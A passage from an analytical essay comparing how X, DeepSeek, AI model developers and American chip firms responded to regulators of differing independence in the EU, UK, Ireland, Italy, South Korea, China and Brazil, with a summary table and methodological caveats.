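The American government took the same course on 24 September 2026, when the Justice Department applied to join the case on the side of X and Musk. US officials had often called the Digital Services Act censorship, but the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) relies on jurisdiction and on the principle that shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. The Commission had treated Musk and his companies as a single economic unit, and the department objected that some of those companies had no connection to X's services.

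A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there was plenty of evidence and that the court would decide. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that he did not expect the case to affect the tariff talks. Washington treated the dispute as a legal matter by asking European judges to decide it, even while the assistant attorney general accused the Commission of trying to "control American engines of innovation".

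X has paid the Commission a fine and agreed to changes, although the Commission's members also negotiate trade, but it refused to give its algorithm to Paris prosecutors, whom no minister may instruct. This is hard to reconcile with the view that independence lowers defiance. It is also hard to reconcile with the perception argument, because X paid six months after the press reported that a trade commissioner had held up Google's fine, when the Commission's reputation for independence should have been at its lowest.

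The harder case, the Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She thinks that if the Commission cannot enforce the Act where the illegality is this clear, nobody will expect it to enforce the Act against disinformation. American pressure may be slowing the Commission down, but Ofcom, which is independent of ministers, has taken about as long over the same images. The Commission has also kept acting against other American companies. On the day Vergnolle's article appeared, it published a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission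 preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Data protection authorities in many countries asked where users' data was going. The Italian and South Korean authorities are useful to compare because both are formally independent and they asked within days of each other.

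Italy's Garante sent DeepSeek its questions on 28 January. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer completely inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission is formally part of the prime minister's organisation, but by law the prime minister does not control its investigations. The EU accepted the commission as independent in its 2021 adequacy decision. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February at the commission's suggestion. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without consent, including users' prompts, which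 went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts by then. It revised its privacy policy and made the app available again within days.

The Garante was probably no less independent than the Korean commission in any way that DeepSeek would have noticed, so a difference in independence probably does not explain DeepSeek's refusal. The Garante's reputation does not explain it either, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks when the Garante blocked it in 2023.

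Timing is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek was a small research company that had become famous in a week, and Italy was among the first countries to write to it. By mid-February, DeepSeek had seen an authority act on an inadequate reply, several governments had banned the app from official devices, and the company had probably hired better lawyers. When Italy's competition authority later investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers, the company offered commitments, and the authority closed the case without a fine.

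The Korean approach may also have helped. The commission proposed a voluntary pause and did not restrict existing users, which made it easy for DeepSeek to cooperate. The Chinese government did not punish either country, though after the Korean suspension its foreign ministry said it hoped countries would avoid politicising trade and technology.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models allows a comparison of how several companies respond to the same enforcer. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and can expect less paperwork from the AI Office.

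The list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the French company Mistral. Google signed but complained that the code could slow down AI in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

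All of these companies faced the same AI Office, under the same commissioners, so the Office's actual independence cannot explain why they chose differently. They might have perceived its independence differently, but Meta and xAI both objected to the code's requirements, and neither cited the Office's closeness to politicians.

Ties to the home government do not explain much either. The US government had urged the EU to drop the code that spring, but most large American developers signed it anyway. A company's own circumstances probably mattered more. Meta was already fighting the Commission over several other laws, and it released its models for anyone to download, which makes them harder to control afterwards.

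Signing a code is also a much smaller step than obeying an order. The Commission could not fine anyone over these models until a year later, and a company that refused to sign still had to comply with the Act. A company's decision on whether to sign shows what it thought of the rules, but only indirectly how it would act in an investigation.

### American chip companies in China

If companies were more defiant toward regulators that governments can instruct, they should be most defiant in China. The country's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and its cases against American companies have closely tracked the US-China trade dispute.

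China's State Administration for Market Regulation opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. It announced a preliminary finding against the company in September 2025, while American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Madrid. The following month it opened an investigation of Qualcomm's purchase of the Israeli chip designer Autotalks, about three weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. After the meeting, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain.

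The cases had some legal basis. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that Nvidia may have broken. According to the Chinese authority, Qualcomm admitted that it had completed the Autotalks deal without notifying the authority. But the timing makes it hard to believe that legal reasons determined when the cases began and ended.

Nvidia said that it complied with the law and would keep cooperating with the authorities, and it did not call its case political. A company that sells a great deal in China and needs official goodwill to keep doing so has good reason to be polite to an enforcer, even one it thinks is acting on political orders. Companies may accuse European enforcers of political motives more freely partly because they trust European officials not to punish them for it.

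The American government behaved as the commitment argument predicts, and negotiated over the investigations because Beijing was able to stop them. This is the clearest support in these cases for the idea that governments bargain over enforcement when they believe the other government can keep its part of a deal. The argument's claim about companies has no such support, since companies openly resisted the least independent enforcer the least.

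### Measures against people

A government that cannot stop a foreign independent enforcer by pressuring the executive there may target individuals instead. In December 2025, a few weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department imposed visa bans on five people whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, was the only one who had held power over a platform. The others ran campaign groups: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

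Washington seems to have chosen the five for their visibility more than their constitutional position. None worked for Ofcom or a data protection authority, but the campaigners among them did not belong to an executive either, and Breton had drawn attention to himself with his public letter to Musk. The bans can also affect an independent regulator indirectly. According to Ofcom (2026), Ahmed's group was among those that supplied evidence on hate and terrorist content before X made its promises in May.

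Brazil is a more direct test. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had X blocked in August 2024 after it disobeyed court orders and no longer had a legal representative in Brazil. X appointed one and paid its fines, and the court let it return in October. No Brazilian minister can give Moraes instructions, but the United States revoked his visa in July 2025 and then froze any assets he had there. It lifted the financial sanctions that December.

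In the same month as the visa decision, President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He cited the court's orders to American platforms and its trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and the trial was probably the more important reason. Brazil's government could not stop the trial, and the court convicted Bolsonaro in September. The enforcer carried on and Washington imposed the tariff anyway, which in Bruegel's game is the outcome that hurts both sides.

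Brazil's experience is strong evidence that a threat can be real even when the executive has no control over the case. Brazil's court was at least as insulated as Ofcom, and the US still imposed an extra tariff. Washington later exempted coffee, beef and other foods, which fits Bruegel's expectation that such measures become hard to sustain. By then, the tariff had already hurt Brazilian exporters over a decision their government did not make.

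### The comparisons side by side

| Company and enforcer | Can the executive direct the case? | What the company did | Political claims and home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Ofcom | No, but ministers can influence the codes | Answered on time, accepted targets on hate content, fixed age checks | Musk accused the government of censorship; Washington threatened retaliation |
| X and the Irish DPC, over Grok Bot | No | Suspended the training when asked | None prominent |
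| X and Coimisiún na Meán | No | Sued repeatedly | Argued in court that the regulator exceeded its powers |
| X, xAI and the Commission, over the 2025 fine | Commissioners decide it themselves | Paid, appealed, agreed to changes | Claims of bias and censorship; Washington applied to join the appeal |
| DeepSeek and the Italian Garante | No | Denied that EU law applied | None prominent |
| DeepSeek and the South Korean commission | No | Admitted failings, paused downloads, changed its practices | Beijing warned against politicising technology |
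| Model developers and the EU code | Commissioners are in charge of the AI Office | Most large American developers signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | Objections to the content; Washington opposed the code |
| Nvidia, Qualcomm and China's competition authority | Yes | Nvidia promised to cooperate; Qualcomm reportedly admitted a breach | Washington negotiated an end to the cases |

The table has seven cases, leaving out the code, to which companies responded in different ways. The company gave the enforcer at least part of what it wanted in three of the five cases that the executive could not direct, and in both of the cases that it could. This is weak evidence that independence makes companies less cooperative, because if independence made no difference, chance would produce a split this lopsided almost half the time (10/21).

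Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the cases as unrelated. Four of the seven involve X, whose owner has unusual habits and an unusually close relationship with the American president. DeepSeek's response in Seoul probably depended on what had just happened to it in Rome. The category "part of the way" also covers responses that range from a promise to cooperate to a change in the product.

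These cases are included because they made the news, and a company that quietly answers a regulator's letter seldom does. If independent enforcers get more quiet cooperation than others, these cases would not show it. Several causes also vary together across the cases. The Commission differs from Ofcom in its exposure to politicians, but also in the size of its market, the law it applies and its history with Musk.

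A handful of cases can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Coimisiún na Meán found that legal protection from ministers is not enough to make a company cooperate. A company may also comply with an enforcer that has no such protection, as X is doing with the Commission. But eight famous disputes cannot show whether independence makes cooperation somewhat more likely on average.

The regulators' own files probably contain better evidence. Ofcom, the DPC and the Commission all send companies formal requests with deadlines, and each knows how often the answers arrive late or incomplete. If they published those figures by company, researchers could compare how the same legal department treats different enforcers in hundreds of ordinary cases. They could also check whether its behavior changes when a country strengthens or weakens an enforcer's protections.
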